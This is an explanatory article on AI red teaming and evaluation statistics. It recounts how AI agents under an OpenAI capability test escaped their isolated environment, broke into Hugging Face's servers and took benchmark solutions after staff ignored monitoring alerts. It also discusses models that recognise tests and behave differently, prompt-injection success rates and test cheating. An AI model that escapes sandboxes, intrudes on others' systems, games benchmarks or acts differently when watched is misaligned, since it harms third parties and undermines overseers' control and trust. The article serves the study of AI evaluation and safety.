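In the ECB's method, the attackers and defenders also go through the attack together afterwards. *TIBER-EU RTTR Guidance* (2025) bases this replay and the repair plan partly on the red team's report. A red team's report is therefore a working document for the people who have to fix the weaknesses. It may be a poor guide for a customer who wants to know how safe the assistant is, since a thorough team will list more weaknesses than a careless one.

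### How AI developers widened the word

Many AI developers use the term "red teaming" much more loosely. In August 2023, thousands of people at DEF CON, a hacker conference, signed up to attack eight language models in an event that the White House co-hosted. The challenges included making a model confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem and making it reveal a fake credit card number. CSET notes that this kind of testing mostly consists of typing prompts and need not involve breaking into anything. Some experts consider it closer to stress testing than to red teaming as security specialists use the term.

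The wider meaning of red teaming is useful because it covers harms that don't require hacking, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, and because the public can take part in a prompting contest without training. But CSET worries that the emphasis on prompts leaves out AI systems that don't work with language and security risks such as model theft.

Feffer and colleagues wanted to find out how much the people who use the term agree on. They examined six publicly reported exercises, on systems including Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and surveyed the research literature. They found no consensus on four basic matters:

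- **The threat model.** Some exercises looked for specific dangers, such as risks to national security. More of them looked for anything "harmful".
- **The object.** Testers examined different kinds of artifact at different stages of development, and sometimes received versions without the usual safeguards.
- **The setting.** Some organisers chose experts and gave them plenty of time. Others used paid crowdworkers or conference visitors with strict time limits, or had language models do the attacking.
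- **The resulting decisions.** There was no standard for what to report or what to do about it. Examples of harmful behaviour became public in only three of the six cases, and in one of those the organisers released all 38,961 attacks.

The differences affect what testers find. Some testers with limited time kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. The bank's red team also concentrated on one easy route, but the bank had set a goal, so that route led to something the bank cared about. If the goal is "anything harmful", testers can keep succeeding at whatever is easiest and leave more difficult dangers unexamined.

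Feffer and colleagues conclude that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". Their evidence covers only what organisations had disclosed, and they acknowledge that companies may do better work in private. They propose a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise, such as what level of risk the organisers would accept, whether the testers' resources match those of a real adversary, and who is responsible for repairs. The bank's rules of engagement cover many of these questions, but nobody at the bank has said what level of risk is acceptable, in this case how much a thief would have to spend before the bank considered the assistant secure enough.

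### Two confusions about the object of the test

In a 2025 article based on a December 2024 workshop, CSET finds the line between red teaming and capability elicitation particularly unclear. People often use the terms interchangeably. When testers elicit a capability, they may switch off the model's safeguards or train it to stop refusing. Red teamers try to get past the safeguards, so the safeguards need to be on.

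For example, suppose testers want to know whether a model can write malicious software. If they remove its safeguards and it writes a working program, they have learned that it can, but they haven't found a weakness in the safeguards. If they leave the safeguards on and it doesn't write one, the safeguards may have worked or the model may be incapable of the task. CSET suggests that exercises meant to test safeguards should include an unguarded version of the model for comparison, which would help to separate these explanations.

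The other confusion is between the model and the system around it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* argues that current exercises concentrate on flaws in models and neglect how models interact with other software, users and institutions. It proposes red teaming the model and, separately, the whole system from first idea to retirement. The team would start by asking whether the problem needs AI, and would later examine the design, the data and how people might come to rely too much on the product.

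The criticism applies to the bank's case, since testing the model alone would not have revealed that the balance tool failed to check who was logged in. A Microsoft exercise also supports the criticism. The team found that an AI video service contained an outdated component with a well-known security flaw, which could have let an attacker reach internal resources. The repair was to update and isolate the component, and no change to a model would have helped.

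The proposed remedy is less convincing as a definition, because it would make "red teaming" cover activities with very different results. The bank's team produced a balance of £4,317.22, while a meeting in which lawyers and engineers challenge the need for a product produces arguments and warnings that people can dispute. Such a meeting resembles the military practice of questioning a plan, and it can prevent more harm than any attack on the finished version. But if the term covers both, a reader who hears that a company red-teamed its product knows even less about what happened.

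### Is red teaming a branch of testing?

The American cybersecurity agency CISA favours a tidier classification. *AI Red Teaming*, by Spring and Bawa, defines the practice as a third-party evaluation of an AI system's safety and security. The paper classifies red teaming as a subset of AI testing and evaluation, which is itself a subset of the testing and evaluation that software engineers have practised for more than four decades.

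Most of their argument concerns the second step. They reply to people who think that AI is too unusual for established methods:

1. AI can endanger people, but so can ordinary software. In the 1980s, a programming fault in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths.
2. AI has to work reliably in new situations, but so does the software that controls a car's brakes.
3. AI is unpredictable, but other programs can also behave very differently after a tiny change in their input. The Therac-25 fault depended on the order in which operations happened to run, which makes such errors hard to reproduce.

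These are good reasons to borrow from software testing, and Spring and Bawa add that companies would save money by not building a second testing process. They are weaker reasons to treat red teaming as just another evaluation. The Therac-25 had no adversary. Ordinary testing could have found its fault, and a count of failures over many treatments would have been informative. The bank team chose where to look, so we can learn very little from counting its successes.

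The definition is also too narrow in requiring a third party. That would exclude Microsoft's red team, which belongs to the company whose products it attacks, and the internal teams that many security departments maintain. Outsiders are often more independent, but internal teams can also find real weaknesses.

With that part removed, the classification is compatible with treating red teaming as a separate practice. The risk is how lawmakers might use the classification. CSET warned in its earlier article that rules that equate red teaming with AI testing would let companies interpret them as they liked. A developer could spend a weekend prompting a model and claim to have met a duty to test. CSET calls red teaming a single phase in a broader process, which is close to CISA's view but makes clear that the other phases still have to happen.

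CISA's case for borrowing from computer security is strongest on how to keep testers inside agreed limits, which Spring and Bawa hardly discuss. Computer security has decades of experience with this, and in July 2026 an AI company showed what can happen when tests go outside those limits.

### The capability test that reached Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and data. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company didn't know who was responsible and had gone to the police. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the agent's actions came from one of its own tests.

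OpenAI (2026) had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal research model on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. To estimate their maximum ability, OpenAI reduced the models' tendency to refuse and left off the filters that restrict such activity in its products. It ran the models in an isolated environment with no direct access to the internet.

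The agents escaped that environment through a previously unknown flaw. They then broke into Hugging Face, which they had identified as a likely source of the benchmark's solutions, and took solutions from its live database. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which draws on OpenAI's later technical report, says that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into the systems of other outside services and of OpenAI itself.

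This was capability elicitation, and nobody had planned an attack on Hugging Face. For Hugging Face, the outcome still resembled a red team's finding, because it proved that an attacker could get in. But unlike a red team's client, Hugging Face hadn't agreed to be tested. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, but that doesn't make up for the lack of consent.

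Several other protections in the bank's rules of engagement were missing. Hugging Face had no contact to call and no list of OpenAI's test machines, so its staff had to treat the intrusion as a real attack. NIST recommends identifying the testers' machines in advance partly to avoid this. The two companies also had no agreement on how to handle private data that the agents might collect.

The failure to stop is harder to excuse, because OpenAI had warnings. Axios reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and decided that the evaluation could continue. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have led to an earlier response. Under the bank's rules, the test would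 have stopped when an agent left its permitted area, and resumed only when someone with authority allowed it.

OpenAI enforced its boundary almost entirely by technical means. A human tester who finds a way past such a boundary knows he isn't allowed to use it, and may lose his job or go to prison if he does. The agents had no comparable reason to hold back. OpenAI's investigation found that training may have encouraged them, since models were sometimes rewarded after exploiting their environment to complete a task.

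The episode also made the test less reliable as a measurement, much as Sol's cheating did in METR's tests, but it revealed a different and arguably more alarming ability. OpenAI concluded that the cyber capabilities seen in artificial tests carry over to real systems. One successful intrusion is enough to establish that this can happen, but not to estimate how often it would.

The bank's red team might also want to use AI agents, which can try far more conversations than people can. The team would then need technical limits to enforce its written rules, such as a network that lets the agents reach only the test copy of the assistant. It would also need a person who watches the agents during the test and can switch them off without asking first.

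## What a test with no failures proves

A single break-in was enough to prove that OpenAI's agents could get into Hugging Face's systems, but no number of harmless conversations can prove that an AI system will never cause harm. A test with no failures still rules out high failure rates, and the cut-off is easy to calculate.

Kaur works through this arithmetic for AI tests in a single-author July 2026 preprint from a security company's laboratory. Kaur doesn't claim the mathematics is new, and readers can check most of the figures with a calculator. Kaur writes that a benchmark can "certify" a low rate of harm, using the word to mean a stated level of statistical support, not attestation.

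### The chance of a clean result

Suppose a system gives a harmful reply in a share *p* of adversarial conversations. Each conversation then has a chance of 1 − *p* of ending harmlessly. If testers run *n* conversations that are independent of each other, the chance that all of them end harmlessly is

(1 − p)^n

The bank from the earlier examples sent its assistant 520 prompts and got no harmful reply. How surprising that is depends on the true rate:

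| True rate of harmful replies | Chance of none in 520 prompts |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 94.9% |

An assistant with a 1% failure rate would almost never produce the bank's result, but one with a 0.1% failure rate, the limit in the invented certification scheme, would produce it more than half the time.

To find out which rates the result rules out, one can look for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

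(1 − p)^520 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.57%

The 95% upper bound is 0.57%, or about one harmful reply in 174. If the true rate were any higher, the bank would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of seeing no harmful replies in the test. The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many tests, not the probability that this assistant's rate is below 0.57%. That probability also depends on what the bank knew about the assistant beforehand.

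By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* trials without a failure is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 520 prompts, this gives 0.58%. Kaur traces the rule to a 1983 medical journal article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?" Doctors had the same problem with complications that hadn't happened yet. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes the problem in reliability engineering too, where dividing failures by trials gives an estimated rate of zero, which is inadequate for anyone who has to guard against the first failure.

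The bound of 0.57% applies to all the harms in the test together. Suppose only 26 of the 520 prompts were attempts to get the assistant to help with fraud. The bank then has only 26 trials, with no failures, from which to estimate how often such prompts succeed, and the upper bound is 10.9%.

### When one failure tells more than a clean result

An upper bound involves one rate at a time, but evaluators often need to know which of two rates is more likely, for example whether a repair has halved the rate of harmful replies. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the observed result at the higher rate divided by its chance at the lower rate. Multiplying the earlier odds in favour of the higher rate by this ratio gives the new odds. If the two rates were equally likely before the test and the ratio is 2, the higher rate is now twice as likely as the lower one.

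For a clean result in *n* trials, with a higher rate *p* and a lower rate half as large, the ratio is

[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^n

If there is exactly one failure, the ratio is 2 × [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]^(n−1). The 2 appears because a conversation is twice as likely to fail at the higher rate. The table gives the results for 520 prompts.

| The two rates | No failures | One failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the lower rate | 6.8 to 1 for the lower rate |
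| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.5 to 1 for the higher rate |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the lower rate | 1.95 to 1 for the higher rate |

At a rate of 1%, the bank should expect about five harmful replies in 520 prompts, and at 0.5% between two and three. One harmful reply is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower one. If both rates were much lower, with one still twice the other, a clean result would be almost certain at either rate and would hardly change the odds between them. A single failure would still shift the odds by almost a factor of two towards the higher rate.

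A clean result and a single failure carry equal weight when the higher rate, *p*, is about ln 2 / *n*, which for 520 prompts is 0.13%. The failure is stronger evidence when *p* is below that, and the clean result is stronger when *p* is above it. Kaur uses this to defend benchmarks against critics who consider them nearly worthless, and notes that when *p* is 1%, a clean result carries 1.4 times the evidence of one failure. The figure is correct but easy to misread, because at that rate both results favour the safer system. A single failure is evidence of higher risk only when *p* is below about 0.27%.

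All this concerns how often a system fails, but a red team usually asks whether it can fail in a particular way at all. For that question, a failure is far more informative than a clean result. Suppose a checking procedure always confirms a real leak of an account balance, and wrongly reports one 1% of the time when the assistant can't leak balances. A confirmed leak then multiplies the odds that the assistant can leak balances by 100. A clean result leaves those odds almost unchanged if leaks are rare, because an assistant that can leak balances would nearly always produce a clean result too.

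### A researcher, a certifier and an attacker

The number of trials someone needs therefore depends on the question. Here are three needs at a harm rate of about 1%:

| Who | What they need | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher comparing two models | To detect that one has a 0.5% rate and the other 1% | About 3,679 prompts for each model |
| A certifier checking one system | To rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence | 299 prompts with no failure |
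| An attacker | One success | 69 attempts for an even chance, 299 for a 95% chance |

The researcher's number assumes that she wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference and accepts a 5% risk of announcing an improvement when there is none. The usual formula is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.842 to the 80% chance. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, this comes to 3,679. If she also wanted to be able to detect that the new model was worse, she would need about 4,670 for each.

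Kaur needs so many prompts because the difference between the models is small and both counts vary by chance. With 520 prompts each, the safer model would give 2.6 harmful replies on average and the other 5.2. But in more than one comparison in five, the safer model would give at least as many harmful replies as the other. In Kaur's simulations, tests with 520 prompts per model detected the difference only 22.6% of the time.

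The certifier needs fewer trials because he compares one system with a fixed limit. The 299 comes from solving 0.99^n = 0.05 and rounding up. The bank's 520 prompts would therefore be enough for a limit of 1%, if the scheme accepted them. They are too few for the scheme's actual limit of 0.1%, which requires 2,995. They are also far too few to show that the bank's assistant is twice as safe as a competitor's.

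An attacker's chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is his success rate per attempt. At a 1% rate, 299 attempts give him a 95% chance. By the same calculation, 299 failed attempts give a certifier 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. It is therefore risky to treat an upper bound as an acceptable level of security. If the bank's true rate were 0.57%, which its clean result only just allows, a thief who scripted 1,000 independent attempts would have a 99.7% chance of at least one success. He might do even better, since he can learn from each attempt.

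### Prompts that resemble each other

The formula (1 − *p*)^n assumes that the trials are independent. Benchmark authors often write a few templates and fill in the details, so a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next nine. The bank then has less evidence than 520 independent trials would provide.

In the extreme case, the 520 prompts belong to 52 families of ten, and the assistant always responds the same way to every prompt in a family. The bank has then effectively run 52 trials, and its upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.57% to 5.6%.

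Most cases are less extreme. Statisticians measure the resemblance within a family by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the replies are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The design effect estimates how much information the resemblance costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where *m* is the size of each family. For families of ten with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 520 prompts are worth about 274 independent ones. Applying the clean-result formula to 274 trials gives an upper bound of 1.09%. With families of 25 and the same correlation, the design effect is 3.4 and the 520 prompts are worth only about 153.

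Kaur cautions that this is only an approximation. It describes how much an average varies, but the bank needs the chance of seeing no failures. A more exact method, the beta-binomial model, lets each family have its own failure rate. For the 52 families of ten with ρ = 0.1, it gives an upper bound of about 0.82%, which is lower than the approximation's bound but higher than the bound the bank would get by ignoring the families.

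The bank can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because it needs failures to see whether they cluster. It could estimate ρ from an earlier version of the assistant that did fail, or choose a cautious value. It could also write more types of prompt, with fewer of each. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, which Kaur examines, shows why a reader needs to know how the replies are grouped. Anthropic took five replies to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. In one flagged case, the model misbehaved in about half the replies to the same prompt, so those replies were clearly related.

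(The bound also takes the scores at face value, although a scorer can miss harmful replies, and *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single reply per prompt would misclassify about 7.5% of prompts for one small model.)

### Prompts unlike real conversations

Even with 520 independent prompts, the bank can draw conclusions only about conversations like those prompts. Suppose 2% of its real conversations concern the account of someone who has died, and the assistant reveals private information in half of them. The true rate of harm is then 1%. If no test prompt mentions a death, the bank could run a million prompts and still get a clean result.

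To apply the bound to real use, the bank has to make a further assumption, for example that real conversations are no more likely to cause harm than the test prompts. This assumption is often reasonable for ordinary customers, since most never try to provoke the assistant. It is much weaker for a determined thief, or for unusual situations that nobody thought to test.

Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar public benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a measure of word similarity, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 with each other but under 0.06 with the real queries. The gap remained when Kaur compared meanings instead of words. The benchmarks therefore don't represent ordinary conversation, though their designers never intended them to. The comparison doesn't measure how closely they resemble real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks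 that could be used to find out.

The model may also have learned to refuse only particular wordings. Kaur cites attacks that succeed by putting a request in the past tense or translating it into another language. If the assistant refuses all 520 prompts as written but answers some when a customer rephrases them, the bank has measured the assistant's reaction to the wording more than to the request. The bank could check by sending several rewritten versions of each prompt, although it should count all versions of a prompt as one family.

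### Models that recognise a test

A system may also behave well in a test because the model recognises that it is being tested. Earlier sections mentioned this possibility for GPT-5.6 Sol, and several 2026 studies give a better idea of how serious the problem is.

Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use when asked. For *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to say which were which. Their main score, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best in its family.

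These scores probably exaggerate what models notice during an actual test, because nobody normally asks them. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit, assuming the models answer honestly. Their records of real use also came from public sources, and may differ from the conversations companies see.

Reading a model's reasoning for remarks about tests is an unreliable way to check whether it recognises one. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined the internal activity of six models whose parameters are public. In each model, a simple detector could separate test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet on an honesty benchmark, at least 93.9% of each model's replies gave no sign of recognising a test. The detector's readings were also weak predictors of which replies mentioned one. The detector may partly pick up differences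 in style between the sets of prompts, so its success doesn't prove that the models infer anything from what it measures.

Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is harder to establish. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, identified 5,000 neurons that are especially active or inactive when a model writes that it is in a test. They then held these neurons at their usual level for other text. The models they studied almost stopped remarking on tests, and one of them, QwQ-32B, also refused harmful requests less often.

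Feng and colleagues found that the written remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in QwQ-32B's refusals. About half the drop came from a part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal directly. The intervention had therefore weakened the model's tendency to refuse as well as its recognition of tests, so the size of the drop doesn't show how much more the model refuses because it thinks someone is testing it.

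The same doubt applies to an Anthropic test of Claude Opus 4.6. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the model's system card, which reports that suppressing one internal sign of test recognition led to "moderate increases in misaligned behavior". It also quotes the card as reporting that Apollo Research did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. For the later Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported some concerning hints of test recognition but "only modest behavioral effects".

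Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote in its reasoning that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions, and sometimes that the user was testing its boundaries. It complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often after the remark about instructions. A test that resembles an exam could therefore make this model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) finds only weak links between detecting a test and behaving differently in it, although it studied the behaviour in depth in just one model.

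The evidence doesn't support a standard correction for the assistant recognising a test, but the bank can calculate the effect of a given assumption. If the assistant recognises 416 of the 520 prompts as a test and never gives a harmful reply when it does, only the other 104 prompts are evidence of how it treats messages it takes to be real. The upper bound on its rate of harmful replies to such messages is then 2.8%. If it recognises all 520, the test gives no upper bound on that rate.

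A tester can at least report how often a model seemed to recognize the test alongside a clean result. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found no sabotage of research in tests of four models, and also measured how often the models mentioned testing. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did not often express a firm belief that it was in a safety evaluation, which makes the clean result somewhat more credible.

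### When a red team finds nothing

Suppose the bank's engineers repair the balance tool and hire a second red team, which tries 500 times to obtain another customer's balance and fails every time. The team chose each attempt based on the previous ones, so the attempts aren't independent draws from any population of attacks, and the formula's upper bound of 0.6% for *n* = 500 doesn't apply. If the team misunderstood the assistant on the first day, all 500 attempts may share that mistake.

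Here, the whole campaign counts as one trial. To get a second trial, the bank has to start again with different people who know nothing about the first team's work. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework in their own favour by counting the attempts within a campaign as separate trials.

A single failed campaign can still be strong evidence. What matters is how often such a team succeeds against unsafe systems, *q*₁, and how often it succeeds against acceptably safe ones, *q*₀. The likelihood ratio after a campaign that finds nothing is

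(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)

Suppose the team breaks into 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails to break into the assistant, the odds that the assistant is unsafe fall to one ninth (0.1 / 0.9) of what they were. If the bank had thought safe and unsafe equally likely, the chance that the assistant is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%.

Now suppose a more aggressive team breaks into 90% of unsafe systems and 85% of safe ones, perhaps because it counts trivial faults as successes. Its failure improves the odds that a system is safe by a factor of only 1.5. If it succeeded equally often against both, its failure would not change the odds at all, however high its success rate. A weak team that breaks into 5% of unsafe systems and 1% of safe ones is nearly as uninformative, with a factor of 1.04. If a team advertises a 90% success rate against unsafe systems, the bank still needs to know its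 success rate against safe ones.

Kaur raises the ratio to the power *n* for *n* independent campaigns. If five teams like the first one all failed to break in, the odds would then improve by a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000. This is too optimistic if the campaigns share a blind spot. Perhaps the first team breaks into only 90% of unsafe systems because the other 10% have a kind of weakness that nobody in the profession looks for. All five teams would then miss it, and their five failures would improve the odds by a factor of only nine, the same as one failure. Using teams with different training should reduce this problem, but the bank can't know by how much.

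The bank also has to estimate both success rates. To estimate *q*₁, it needs a positive control, a system it knows is unsafe. It could secretly prepare ten copies of the assistant with a faulty balance tool and ten with a sound one, and see how often separate teams succeed against each kind. This would be expensive and give only a rough estimate. If the teams found nine of the ten faults, the 95% interval for their success rate would run from about 56% to nearly 100%. If the true rate were 56%, and the rate against sound copies were 10%, a failed campaign would improve the odds that the assistant is safe by a factor of about two, compared with nine if the true rate were 90%.

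AI developers build such controls. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 study that tested whether the company's auditing methods could catch models trained to sabotage the company openly. According to the study's title, they can. This is useful, but a model that sabotages openly is presumably easier to catch than one that hides its intentions, just as a planted fault may be easier to find than a natural one. Kaur adds that developers often build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests succeed against them. The rate for safe systems is even harder to estimate, because someone must first establish that those systems are safe.

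### From the cost of a mistake to a sample size

A 95% standard is a convention, and a bank with more to lose should ask for more evidence. Kaur uses a common rule from decision theory to calculate how much more it needs.

Suppose that releasing an unsafe assistant would cost the bank £10 million and delaying a safe one would cost £100,000. Because the first mistake costs 100 times as much, the bank should release the assistant only if the odds that it is unsafe are no more than 1 to 100. At those odds, releasing and waiting have the same expected cost, about £99,000.

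If the odds were even before the test, a clean result has to improve them by a factor of 100. In general, the likelihood ratio must be no greater than

τ = 1 / (L × O)

where *L* is the cost of a wrong release divided by the cost of a needless delay, and *O* is the odds before the test that the assistant is unsafe. The bank then looks for the smallest number of clean trials that reaches τ:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]

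where *p* is the rate that counts as unsafe and half of *p* counts as safe.

| Unsafe rate | L = 10 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

These numbers assume even odds, before the test, that the assistant is unsafe. If earlier evidence justified putting that chance at 10%, the bank would need about 4,800 trials instead of 9,204. The bank has an incentive to underestimate that chance, so an outside reviewer should ask where the 10% came from.

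The rule also depends heavily on comparing *p* with half of *p*. It treats a rate of 0.1% as a £10 million mistake and a rate of 0.05% as perfectly acceptable, although the lower rate would presumably do about half as much damage. If the safe assistant never gave a harmful reply, the bank would need 4,603 trials instead of 9,204. Kaur chose a halving because safety reports often claim one, and acknowledges that the harm rates in the worked examples are assumptions, since developers publish few real ones. A clean test has to be about ten times larger when the rate that matters is ten times lower, and this pattern is more reliable than any single entry.

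Testing becomes impractical when the unsafe rate is low enough. If a developer can run 100,000 independent trials and wants a clean result to improve the odds that the system is safe by just a factor of two, the lowest unsafe rate it can test for is about one in 72,000. Kaur says nobody has shown that help with biological or chemical weapons is at least this common, but doesn't claim that it is rarer. A benchmark ten times larger would lower the limit to one in 720,000, which could still be too high for a system with hundreds of millions of users.

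The limit applies to tests that sample conversations passively. A skilled red team may find a rare failure much sooner, and Kaur considers how much sooner to be the most important open question. It may also be possible to estimate rare failures with fewer trials. Goodfire, an AI research company, lists a May 2026 study by Aranguri and Pernice titled *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*. If a thirtyfold saving also applied to clean results, the bank would need about 300 trials instead of 9,204.

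Where no feasible test is large enough, Kaur recommends that developers say so and rely on other kinds of evidence. For example, an engineer can confirm the repair to the bank's balance tool by reading the code. This tells the bank more about the tool than any number of conversations without a failure could, but it doesn't show whether the assistant might get another customer's balance some other way.

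## Why attack success rates seldom rank systems

When a red team succeeds several times, it can summarize its findings as an attack success rate, the share of attack goals it achieved. People use these rates to argue that one system is safer than another.

The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol, show how confusing such rates can be. In summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published the family's rates for prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to override an AI system's instructions, often by hiding new ones in a web page or email that the system reads. The first column of rates comes from Anthropic's report on its own model, Claude Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026). The second gives OpenAI's results for hidden instructions, from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection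 Gains and Agent Risks*.

| Model | Anthropic: success within 15 attempts | OpenAI: average success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

Sol is the hardest of the three to hijack according to Anthropic's figures and the easiest according to OpenAI's. Both rankings can be correct, because the companies used different tests and counted success differently. OpenAI also reports a third figure for Sol, a success rate of about 0.05% for attacks that come directly from the user.

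### From a percentage to a claim about safety

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova and five colleagues at Microsoft ask when it makes sense to compare attack success rates. They begin with a medical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. Reporting those figures makes a descriptive claim about the people in the trial. Saying that other patients would also survive longer is an inferential claim, because it goes beyond the people observed. Calling the new treatment superior is an evaluative claim, because it also assumes that three-year survival matters more than, say, side effects or cost.

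If a red team achieves 65% of its goals against one system and 40% against another, calling the second system safer is still an evaluative claim. Making a system safer can also have side effects. Anthropic reported that on some cybersecurity tests, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor but also refused more requests that it should have accepted. A security engineer might reasonably prefer the older model for that reason.

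The inferential step needs an estimand (the true rate behind the observed one), which Chouldechova and colleagues define with a threat model that has three parts:

- **Success criteria** state which replies count as undesirable for a given request. For the bank's thief, the reply must contain another customer's true balance.
- **A distribution of goals** describes what attackers want and how often they want it. Some thieves might be after balances, others addresses.
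- **Conditions** cover the attacker's access, resources and information, such as an ordinary account and two weeks of free time.

An attack success rate estimates the probability that an attacker under given conditions achieves a goal drawn from a given distribution. A test only approximates this probability, because it uses a list of prompts in place of the goals and a scorer in place of the success criteria.

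A sound comparison then has two requirements. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the two estimands are worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another fails this requirement even if both rates are counted correctly. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates measure those estimands accurately. Precision alone satisfies neither requirement. A red team could define failure as any reply containing the word "hibiscus", measure it perfectly, and learn nothing about safety.

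### One response against 392

Huang and colleagues tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older model from Meta. They reported a success rate of 0.89 for their own attack, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for an established one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). But they judged GCG on a single response to each harmful request, while for their own attack they generated 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one.

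If a single response has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful response in 392 is

1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98

The number of tries could therefore account for much of the difference between 0.89 and 0.31. Generation Exploitation may still be the better attack, but we can't tell from these two numbers. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving GCG 392 tries as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues also measured what repetition alone achieves. A large study by Chu and colleagues had compared 17 attacks on eight models, allowing roughly 50 attempts per request for the attacks but only one for the unaltered requests. The unaltered requests succeeded 31% of the time against Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in the study. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same requests 50 times each, 83% succeeded at least once. The best of the 17 attacks had reached 88%, and many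 of the others had stayed below 60%. The comparison is rough, since the two teams used different scorers and the second team chose a setting that makes replies more varied. It still suggests that anyone who claims success for a sophisticated attack using many attempts should first show that it beats plain repetition.

Giving both sides the same number of attempts makes the rates comparable, but the ranking can still depend on which number the tester chooses. Suppose system A always gives a harmful reply to 5% of requests and never to the rest, while system B has a 1% chance of giving one to any request, each time somebody asks:

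| Attempts per request | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 50 | 5% | 39.5% |
| 392 | 5% | 98% |

The bank has to decide which attacker it is worried about before it can say which system is safer, because system B is safer against someone who asks once, while system A is safer against someone who uses a script to ask repeatedly for several hours.

Real systems fall somewhere between A and B. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan succeeded against that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the success rate with 100 attempts would be about 99%. Some goals were presumably much harder to achieve than others, so repetition helped less. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in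 Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) estimates success at large numbers of attempts by modelling how the chance varies between requests. This could help compare two systems that testers attacked for different lengths of time, provided it models that variation correctly.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every attempt succeeds, to measure how reliable the attack is. If each of five attempts has an independent 20% chance of success, the "attack success rate" is 0.03% under this rule and 67% under the usual one, which requires only one success.

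### What developers disclose

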